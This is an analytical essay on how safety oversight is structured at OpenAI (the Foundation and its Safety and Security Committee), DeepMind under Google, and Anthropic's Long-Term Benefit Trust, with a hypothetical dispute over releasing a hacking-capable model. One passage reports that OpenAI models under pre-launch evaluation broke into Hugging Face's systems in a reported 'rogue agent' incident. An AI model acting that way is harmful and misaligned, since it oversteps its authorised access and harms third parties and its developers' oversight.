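The OpenAI Charter is a 2018 statement of principles. It has weaker standing than the mission because it is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation. Its most unusual promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The PBC must publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's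 office called this requirement one of the key concessions the state had won.

The same critics point out that the promise would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate. It is not, so a stockholder could not cite a clause there that obliges OpenAI to stop competing. Even if there were such a clause, OpenAI would decide whether a competitor shared its values and was close enough to AGI. The states have a better argument than a stockholder would, because dropping the promise altogether would be hard to reconcile with the terms on which they let the recapitalization proceed.

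### What the safety committee can stop

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. At first the committee only made recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose products it would review (OpenAI, 2024). A board resolution of 15 September 2024 gave the committee its present powers, and Altman left the committee that month. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

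The SSC belongs to the Foundation, but under Delaware law the PBC's own board manages the PBC, and a shareholder's committee has no authority over it. The memorandum therefore requires a contract in which the PBC gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, so the PBC would breach a contract with its parent if it ignored the SSC.

The SSC can require the PBC to reduce a risk before going further, and it can halt the release of a model. It can do this even when the model falls below OpenAI's risk thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company's rules require extra safeguards. That discretion is valuable because thresholds depend on tests, which may miss abilities that a model shows only with better tools or more time.

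The chair of the safety committee must be a director of the Foundation and may not be a director of the PBC. The memorandum allows the other members to sit on both boards. Kolter, the chair, can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about safety and security. When Kolter joined the committee in 2024, OpenAI announced that the other members were Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman and Altman. All five later became directors of the PBC.

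### A disputed release

Suppose in March 2027 the PBC finishes Marlin, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. In OpenAI's tests, Marlin scores just below the threshold for dangerous hacking ability. A competitor has launched a similar model, and the PBC's managers want to release Marlin in two weeks. The SSC would rather have an outside laboratory test it for two months first.

The committee can object only if it learns of a reason to. Kolter reads the launch papers that go to the PBC's board and can listen to the discussion, but his right to information depends mostly on what the board receives. If one tester found that Marlin did much better with a different set of tools, and her manager left that out of the board's papers, neither Kolter nor the directors would know. The Foundation can ask for access to the model and to the PBC's staff, so it could run its own tests. It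 would need people with the time and skill, and *Not For Private Gain* doubts that part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own.

Before the committee votes, the managers argue that Marlin will help companies repair their software before criminals attack it. This is a proper argument because it appeals to the mission. Some committee members may already have heard the launch plan as PBC directors and approved of it. If the committee still votes for the delay, it does not have to prove that Marlin crossed a threshold.

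The PBC should then wait for the test results, but the managers might look for a way around the decision. They could offer Marlin to fifty chosen customers and call it a preview instead of a release, or keep it inside OpenAI and use it to write the company's code. The committee oversees the development of models as well as their deployment, but the strongest measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. Whether the SSC could stop a training run or ban internal use depends on its contract with the PBC and on the 2024 resolution, which OpenAI has not published.

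The managers could also appeal to the Foundation's full board. A board can normally change its committees' powers and membership. The Foundation's board would have to notify California before materially reducing the SSC's authority, but it could replace a member other than the chair without reducing that authority. Most of the directors who would decide also sit on the PBC's board.

If the PBC released Marlin anyway, the Foundation could sue on the contract or dismiss the PBC's directors. Both steps require a decision by the Foundation's board, so directors who had approved the release at the PBC would have to vote to sue their own company or remove themselves. The attorneys general could step in if they refused. Speed would also matter, because OpenAI can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but no court could recover Marlin's weights once customers had downloaded them.

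### Whom the rules bind

The SSC oversees the Foundation and its "controlled affiliates", which include the PBC and the PBC's subsidiaries. The term does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or SoftBank, investors that OpenAI does not control, and it would not cover a joint venture in which OpenAI held a minority stake. Microsoft's superintelligence team can therefore train and release a model like Marlin without the SSC's approval. The rule that directors consider only the mission is similarly limited, because it applies to people when they act as directors of the PBC and does not bind their other employers.

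If the SSC halted Marlin, Microsoft might still request it under its licence, and the PBC would have to choose between its contract with Microsoft and its contract with the Foundation. The undefined safety guardrails in the October 2025 licence terms might allow the PBC to refuse, if they still apply. If Microsoft obtained the model, the SSC could not tell Microsoft how to use it.

The Foundation is an unusual parent. It could not start a second laboratory with no safety rules as easily as Calder, the invented owner of Lantern, could. It has the same mission as its subsidiary, its directors owe their duties to that mission, and the SSC's oversight covers any company the Foundation controls. But the committee would have no authority over a laboratory that the Foundation invested in without controlling.

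### What the Foundation may do in AI itself

The memorandum does not limit the Foundation to supervising the PBC or making grants. It requires the PBC to support the Foundation's work free of charge, under a services agreement that cannot be ended without the Foundation's consent. The support includes advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and the PBC's employees, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

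As written, this right is generous. The Foundation could ask for early access to every new model and for twenty researchers to test them, and the PBC would find it hard to refuse. The Foundation could also publish safety research that the PBC had no commercial reason to fund.

The Foundation would find it harder to justify training its own frontier model. The Foundation and the PBC must both act reasonably, and any access to research has to preserve the value of the intellectual property. If the Foundation wanted to use the PBC's methods to build a rival to ChatGPT and give it away, the PBC could object that this would destroy the value of those methods. The Foundation would also be competing with the company that accounts for most of its wealth, and most of the directors who would have to approve the project also serve on the PBC's board.

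The OpenAI Foundation's announcements so far have been philanthropic. In March 2026 it committed at least $1 billion over the following year to AI-related projects, including research on Alzheimer's disease and AI safety measures for young people, according to CNA's *OpenAI's nonprofit arm names leaders, plans to spend at least $1 billion*. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead work on AI safety. The Foundation has since announced projects on speech, public health data and forecasts for small farmers. These projects use AI or prepare people for it, and none is a second frontier laboratory.

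The safety programme is part of a $25 billion commitment, split between health and "AI resilience", that OpenAI announced with the recapitalization. Not For Private Gain predicts conflicts of interest in the AI resilience spending. Research that exposes dangers in OpenAI's models would cost the PBC money, while a retraining programme that teaches unemployed people to use ChatGPT would bring it customers. The foundation could answer this criticism by letting outside scientists choose some of the grants.

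### The committee's first year under the new rules

The first serious public test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and with "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

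The SSC's power to halt releases could not have prevented the damage in this incident, because the models caused it while OpenAI was still testing them before launch. The committee could have helped only by using its wider authority over development practices, for instance to require properly isolated test systems.

OpenAI also paused some model development for two weeks that summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* attributes the pause to the company and does not mention the SSC. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, with what it called stronger safeguards. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, an Argentine report based on TechCrunch's, says the SSC makes the final decision on such releases, so the committee presumably allowed this one. The report also says Kolter had not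 commented publicly on the recent incidents.

Later that month OpenAI withdrew a planned release of another model, GPT-6.1, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). The SSC exists to produce this kind of outcome, but it is unclear whether the committee ordered the withdrawal, advised it or only heard about it from the managers.

#### The second independent seat

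Kolter was the only OpenAI Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, and the states had given OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September, and he also joined the SSC. He is only a non-voting observer at the PBC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, later founded the Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

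The appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. California's condition requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) in addition to the chair. The new director qualifies if "current" means anyone on the board when the year ends, but not if it means someone who was already a director in October 2025. The first reading suits the purpose better, since a new director has no history of approving the PBC's plans, and the Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to both states.

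Christiano's stated views suggest he may not simply approve whatever OpenAI proposes. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He also thinks developers should slow down where necessary. However, he has one vote on the committee, and in his government work he will recuse himself from matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

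#### Plans to list shares

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It had not decided on the timing and said that "it may be a while", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In July, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company could list in 2027. The two directors added to the board were David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY.

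A listing alone would not end the Foundation's control, because buyers of ordinary shares would have no right to appoint directors. But if the SSC halted an important model after a listing, the share price could fall the same day, reducing the value of the Foundation's own stake. Outside shareholders could respond by voting to remove PBC directors, though removal would still require a two-thirds vote.

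### Is the Foundation independent enough?

Critics object most to the overlap between the two boards. When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported the argument of Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee behind Not For Private Gain, that this seriously weakens the Foundation's power to hire and fire the PBC's directors. Directors who sit on both boards would have to dismiss themselves, which people rarely do. The 2026 appointments reduced the overlap only slightly. Adding Vélez, Vince and Christiano to the eight directors on OpenAI's structure page gives the Foundation eleven directors, nine of whom serve on both boards.

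OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and the business advancing together. This argument has some merit, since parents commonly put their own people on a subsidiary's board, and a Foundation board that knew the company only from reports would be easier to mislead. Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that the Foundation directors' legal duty to the mission partly makes up for the overlap, because the attorneys general can enforce it. The states also required directors who serve on both boards to take yearly training on their duties, although the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

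The overlap between the boards does less legal harm on safety than on other subjects, because a director who sits on both must consider only the mission in either role when the subject is safety. The two duties differ on prices, advertising or political spending, where the PBC's directors may weigh profit but the Foundation's directors still owe their loyalty to the mission. The SSC has no approval right over those subjects unless they raise a safety issue. The remaining problem on safety is a human one, since a director who has spent a year planning a product with its managers may find it hard to vote against it in their Foundation role.

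The directors' independence is also open to question. California requires a majority of the PBC's board to be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Obsolete counted four of the eight original directors as plausibly not independent. One is Altman, who is an employee. The other three, Taylor, D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its success, according to research by two watchdog groups that Obsolete cites.

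The Foundation has its own financial interest. Besides its 26% stake, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards fast releases. OpenAI presents the warrant as a link between the charity's resources and the company's long-term growth. Both descriptions are accurate. The mission-only rule requires the committee's members to disregard the money, but a charity that hopes to spend it on curing diseases may still find good reasons to let the company grow.

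If most directors were loyal to the PBC, the Class N shares would mainly protect them from other shareholders. Not For Private Gain makes this point and cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. The shares would then still constrain Microsoft and any hostile bidder, but would do little for safety.

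Critics also ask for evidence that the nonprofit will ever overrule the company. Obsolete argues that OpenAI's scandals under the old structure, when the nonprofit had more power than it does now, show how little governance alone can do. The clearest case of the nonprofit overruling management is still its dismissal of Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days. In a May 2025 letter to California, OpenAI (2025) said that its critics were spreading "serious misconceptions" and that the nonprofit controlled the company and would continue to do so. When the deal closed, OpenAI called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

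No veto by the SSC is publicly known, but this is weaker evidence of a passive committee than it may seem, because managers who expect a refusal may fix a model or withdraw it before the committee votes. A strong committee would then have the same public record as a passive one. Not For Private Gain suggested that the states could distinguish the two by requiring the SSC to write down its reasons at the time of each important decision. State attorneys general could then review those reasons. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings has said that OpenAI committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, has promised to watch the company closely.

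## Safety conditions in an acquisition at DeepMind and Google

Unlike OpenAI, whose nonprofit parent shares its mission, DeepMind has had a commercial parent since January 2014, when Google bought the London laboratory for a reported £400 million. Its founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, reportedly sold on the conditions that Google would keep DeepMind's technology out of military and surveillance work and that an ethics and safety board would oversee the technology's use. The founders then spent about six years seeking a more independent structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021.

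### The conditions of sale

A laboratory that sells itself has the most bargaining power just before it signs. Afterwards the buyer controls the company, so, as with Calder and Lantern, a condition is secure only if someone independent of the buyer can enforce it. The sellers can have the buyer make a promise in the sale contract. They can also keep a special share whose holder must approve certain changes, or leave the technology with an independent body that licenses it to the company.

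DeepMind's founders seem to have relied on promises. Neither side has published the contract, but according to The Verge (2025), Hassabis told Wired in 2015 that the acquisition terms prevented military or surveillance uses of DeepMind's technology. In 2019, The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that the parties had signed a separate Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the ethics board would control any AGI DeepMind created.

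If that report is right, Google had accepted a limit on its use of DeepMind's most important product. But like the AGI clause in Microsoft's licence, the agreement would do little until someone decided that a system was AGI.

The military condition bound Google from the start, but it covered only DeepMind's technology and left most of Google's business unaffected. Google could still sell armed forces the work of its other AI teams, including Google Brain, its research group in California.

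Either promise would have been difficult to enforce. If Google had made the promises to the founders, they could have sued as sellers, but a military contract would have cost them no money, so damages would have been small. They would have needed an injunction, a court order requiring Google to stop, against their own employer. If Google had made the promises only to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent company.

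### One meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board held its only known meeting in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the attendees included Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, its chairman Eric Schmidt, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. According to *The control key* (2023), an article in Time, Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work soon after Hassabis warned him that superintelligent machines might dispose of humanity.

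Musk's chief of staff at the time told Isaacson that Musk came away thinking the board was worthless, because Google's people had no intention of accepting limits on their power. Musk was not a neutral observer, since four months later he and Sam Altman launched OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google. Hoffman was among its first donors.

That conflict of interest would have badly weakened the board even if Google had been enthusiastic about it. The members needed to see DeepMind's unpublished research to judge whether it was safe, and Google had strong reason not to show it to people who were financing a competitor. In 2015 few outsiders understood advanced AI well enough to challenge Google's executives, and some of those who did wanted their own laboratories. Google could have looked for members without those ambitions, such as academics or retired judges, and paid technical staff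 to advise them.

### The talks, from 2015 to 2021

In the same month as the SpaceX meeting, Google announced that it would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet. This gave DeepMind's founders an opening to ask for a separate place in the group. The fullest account of what followed is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis.

#### Nine directors

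Mallaby reports that the founders proposed a board of nine, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If Alphabet wanted to sell a DeepMind system to a defence ministry and DeepMind's directors objected, each side would have three votes and need two of the independents for a majority. The independents would therefore decide any serious dispute between the two sides, so control of the board would depend on who could choose and replace them.

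Alphabet would also have had to give up some of its powers as a shareholder. English law lets shareholders dismiss a director by a simple majority, whatever the company's articles provide, but a company can get around this with weighted votes. In *Bushell v Faith* (1970), the House of Lords upheld articles that tripled a director's votes whenever the shareholders voted on removing him. DeepMind's independent directors would have needed similar protection, or Alphabet could have dismissed them for making decisions it disliked.

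#### The term sheet and Pichai's objection

By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short outline of a deal's main points, written before the contract. Term sheets are rarely meant to be binding, and this one did not lead to a final agreement. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

His objection was serious. Google was putting AI into search, translation and its voice assistant, and was paying for DeepMind's research. Under the founders' plan, a board that Google did not control could have withheld a model that Google's products needed. An ordinary supplier can also refuse a customer, but that customer does not usually finance the supplier and can buy elsewhere.

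The founders could have answered part of the objection by separating current products from future AGI. Google would have had free use of a system that translated menus, while the nine directors controlled anything above a set level of capability. But the two sides would have needed to agree on that level and on who would measure it. General-purpose models have since made the two categories harder to separate, because the same model can translate a menu and look for flaws in software.

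#### A plan to leave

The founders also planned to leave Google with $5 billion of outside money, according to Mallaby, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. DeepMind's costs in 2018 were roughly £570 million, or about $760 million, according to its accounts, so $5 billion would have paid for about six and a half years at that rate. In practice the money would have run out sooner, because costs were rising quickly and DeepMind earned its revenue from other Alphabet companies, which might have stopped buying.

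#### The "global interest company"

The founders wanted what they called a "global interest company", a form that does not exist in English law. The closest form in name is the community interest company, which Parliament created for social enterprises. Such a company must satisfy a regulator that it benefits the community, and an "asset lock" stops it from handing its property to its owners cheaply. A similar lock would have suited DeepMind well because it would have prevented Alphabet from simply taking the technology back. Without a statute for the global version, the founders had to write every protection into contracts and articles, and Alphabet had to agree to each one.

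In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff that the talks were over after six years. The Wall Street Journal broke the news the following month and reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work. The founders had proposed a board on which Alphabet would hold a third of the seats.

### Why Google was the stronger side

When Google bought DeepMind's shares, it gained control of the patents, code and trained models that the founders wanted to take with them. Work that employees produced later also belonged to the company, because English law generally gives employers the inventions and copyright that arise from employees' ordinary duties. If the founders had left, they would have kept their general knowledge but would have had to rebuild everything else.

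The researchers' employment contracts were with DeepMind, so the founders could not transfer the staff to a new company either. Each researcher would have had to resign, and English courts will enforce a ban on joining a competitor if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had barred some of its London staff from joining competitors for as long as a year, on full pay. If the contracts were similar during the talks, a new laboratory might have had to wait up to a year for its researchers.

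OpenAI's staff had a much stronger bargaining position in November 2023, because they were free to join Microsoft, which already had a licence to their work. DeepMind's founders had pledges of money but no licence. Google still could not ignore them, because the laboratory's value depended on scientists who might follow Hassabis. This probably explains why Google kept negotiating for so long.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left the company in August 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop, an independent public benefit corporation that aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Alphabet became a founding investor and will supply the computing. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in the company's financial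 interest. DeepMind's founders had wanted the same freedom, but their request was harder for Google to grant because they were asking it to part with a company it had already bought and was using, while Dean was starting a new one.

### The hospital records

DeepMind's health unit is an early test of how long a subsidiary's assurances last. In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, began giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to help it build Streams, an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. The UK's data protection regulator found in 2017 that the hospitals had not complied with the law when they shared the records. DeepMind meanwhile assured the public that it would never connect patients' data with Google accounts, products or services, and appointed an independent panel to review the unit each year.

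In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move into a new health division at Google. The reviewers' panel closed. Critics, including the legal scholar Julia Powles, called the move a betrayal of trust. Google replied that the hospitals would still control the records and decide how to use them.

Google's reply was narrowly correct, since moving a team does not by itself link a kidney patient's blood tests to her Gmail account. But many patients would have understood the assurance to mean that Google would stay away from their records, and now Google's own staff were to run the service that processed those records. DeepMind had made the assurance alone and could not guarantee how its parent would organize the group. The reviewers DeepMind had appointed could not prevent their own dismissal.

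Unlike the patients and the panel, each hospital was party to a contract, which Google could not take over without the hospital's agreement. Most hospitals agreed in 2019. Yeovil District Hospital, a small hospital in Somerset, did not, and its patients' records were not transferred.

### Google's military contracts and its own principles

While DeepMind's founders were negotiating, Google took on work elsewhere in the company for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to help analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees protested in 2018. Google let the contract lapse and published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

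The principles went further than the 2014 condition because they covered AI from every part of Google. They were also easier to undo, because Google had announced them on its own initiative and could change them without anyone's consent, whereas it had made the 2014 promise as part of the deal to acquire DeepMind.

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud computing agreement with the Israeli government worth roughly $1.2 billion. A rule about weapons is hard to apply to a cloud contract because the customer rents computers and ready-made AI tools, and the provider may not know whether a ministry is using them to sort tax returns or search for a suspect's face. Google has maintained that it did not design Nimbus for highly sensitive or classified military work.

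None of this clearly broke the 2014 condition. If Maven and Nimbus used only technology from Google's other teams, the condition did not apply to them. That defence depended on being able to tell DeepMind's technology from the rest of Google's.

### The merger with Google Brain

Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain in April 2023, after ChatGPT and Microsoft had put Google's search business under pressure. Google had run DeepMind as a separate company within Alphabet, according to The Verge's 2023 interview with Hassabis, and the merger brought it into Google itself. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which later built the Gemini models.

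The merger left DeepMind without separate technology for a special mandate to protect. Before the merger, a Google lawyer could have checked whether a contract used DeepMind's code, but Gemini combines the work of both laboratories and runs throughout Google's products. If all of Gemini counts as DeepMind's technology, the 2014 condition would bar any military from using Google's main AI model. If the condition covers only what DeepMind had made on its own, it applies to systems that matter less each year. Google has not said which reading it accepts, or whether the sellers ever released it from the promise.

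In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind staff, roughly 5% of the division, signed a letter urging Google to end its contracts with military organizations. The Verge's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts* (2024) notes that the signatories did not base their concern on the politics of any particular conflict. According to Time, which first reported the letter, they asked Google to investigate how military customers were using its technology, to cut those customers off, and to create a body that would prevent such use in future. DeepMind's founders thought they had already obtained a ban on military use and an oversight body when they sold the company ten years earlier.

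### The end of the weapons pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI Principles. Hassabis and another executive explained the change, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that also supports national security. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) reported that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but noted that some countries were building them. He said Google remained committed to international law and had "the right committees" to consider difficult cases.

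The change replaced a rule with the judgment of Google's managers. An outsider could check a weapons contract against the old list to see whether Google had kept its word. Under the new principles, managers weigh a project's benefits against its risks, and an outsider would need to know their private reasoning to tell whether they had done so properly. The new approach has an advantage, because a flat ban on weapons work could rule out purely defensive systems as well as offensive ones.

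Google used the new freedom in April 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement amended an existing $200 million contract, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). The news broke hours after more than 560 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse this kind of arrangement, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reported.

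Tom's Hardware reports that the contract contains language against using the system for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". But it denies Google any right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions and requires Google to help adjust the model's safety settings when the government asks. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety mechanisms in a similar deal, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

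Suppose a military unit uses Gemini to rank possible targets, and an officer approves each one after looking at it for ten seconds. A Google engineer might not consider that appropriate oversight. But if the Pentagon considers it appropriate and lawful, Google can't veto it, and may have to help change Gemini's filters if they block the task. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

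#### Google's reasons

Google told employees in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and intends to continue. Its public statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), describes the company as one of many that support national security. Fortune (2026) adds two arguments that Google did not have at the time of Maven. First, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms, so Google's refusal would not have kept AI off classified networks. Second, refusing could have been expensive. Anthropic, in which Google was investing $10 billion that same month, had refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk.

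The second argument is stronger than the first, since few companies would willingly invite that designation. If several suppliers each point to the others, as the first argument does, none has a reason to refuse. Google was also large enough that its refusal would have changed the bargaining for everyone else. It did still turn down some work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

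### Influence from inside

Mallaby reports that Hassabis came to see influence inside Google as a better safeguard than the formal structures he had spent years pursuing. Events at OpenAI lend this view some support. OpenAI's nonprofit board had nearly all the formal power that DeepMind's founders had wanted, but when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, he was reinstated within a week. Hassabis took charge of AI research for all of Google. As head of an independent DeepMind, he would have had no say over what Google Brain built.

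An ethics review led Google to withdraw from the drone contest, though no contract required it to and nobody had to sue. This is a small piece of evidence for the same conclusion.

This kind of influence depends on who holds which job, though, and Google can change that at any time. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, and he reports to Pichai without the title of chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three DeepMind engineers who saw this as a transfer of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One called it a small step in a gradual trend. A Google spokesperson disputed that account and said DeepMind would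 keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Commercial pressure is a simpler explanation than a dispute over safety. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, competitors had overtaken Google in coding, and well-known researchers were leaving. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) also reports a former employee's complaint that Hassabis was rarely seen where the London staff worked on Gemini. But a safeguard that disappears when products run late is weak, because companies are most tempted to cut corners when they have fallen behind.

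The same summer, in August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the Google division that handles lobbying and public policy. Google had moved its Responsible AI teams into DeepMind in 2024 "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. Members of the team feared losing access to Gemini's developers, and Google turned down some who asked to stay in DeepMind's research teams, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer, but its reason for the 2024 move suggests that the distance will matter unless the team keeps its previous access.

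#### A researcher's attempt

Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, tried to influence Google from a much lower position. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he describes months of lobbying Google's leaders, first over its contracts with immigration authorities and then over the Pentagon deal. In February 2026 he approached Jeff Dean, who suggested that he email Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google's cloud business. Turner also drafted a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. Google signed the Pentagon deal without evaluating the framework, and he resigned in June.

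Turner recounts that after the deal Hassabis insisted that Google's AI principles "haven't changed", although they no longer included the list of forbidden applications. Hassabis may have meant that the company still weighed harms and benefits as before, but nobody outside the relevant committees can check this. Turner wrote in Transformer that DeepMind was an experiment in responsible corporate governance that had finally failed.

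He judges Hassabis's view harshly, but the Pentagon deal is not a clear test of it. Hassabis had publicly defended national security work more than a year earlier, so he may have had plenty of influence and seen no reason to use it against the deal. In that case, the founders' original condition failed without a legal dispute, because the person best placed to insist on it had changed his mind about military work. If Google had made the promise to an independent body, it would at least have had to persuade that body as well.

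### The union's demands

Some of DeepMind's London staff are now seeking safety conditions through a union, as the founders did through a board. They launched the effort in May 2026, and 98% of Communication Workers Union members at the laboratory backed it in a vote. According to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, they want Google to stop supplying AI to the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military, restore the weapons pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

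Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through a public conciliation service. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to trigger a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarizing a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. An organizer from the Communication Workers Union complained that management had treated the earlier meetings as a box-ticking exercise. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. By 1 December the organizers expected a vote soon, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

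Even a clear win would give the union little formal say over which customers Google serves. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) points out that UK law limits a recognized union's influence to matters such as working conditions. Google would not have to negotiate over the Pentagon contract or the ethics body. The right to refuse a project is more promising, because it concerns what an employer may order an employee to do. It would protect a researcher who refused to adapt Gemini for a weapon, but Google could still give the task to a colleague in California, where the London union has no members.

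## Investors without votes at Anthropic

After selling their company, DeepMind's founders spent six years asking its owner for independence. Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, instead protected its independence by selling shares without votes. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic but hold only these non-voting shares. Neither is known to have accepted any limit on its own AI research in exchange for its stake.

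### The Trust's directors and the founders' vote

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes two bodies with power over the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share entitles its holder to any of Anthropic's profits.

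Anthropic (2026) says the trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five trustees.

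The Trust has the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. In early October 2026 it had filled only three, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, former White House official Chris Liddell, and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the fourth had been vacant since May. The Trust's appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats, and under the charter then in force, chief executive Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The Trust has a reliable majority only when the trustees fill all four seats.

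The Trust has no direct power to dismiss Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade the directors it elects to do so, or replace them with people who would. The founders could not outvote the Trust, because their shares do not count in the election of those directors. But trustees who tried this would risk losing much of the staff, as OpenAI's board did in November 2023, when most employees prepared to follow the chief executive out.

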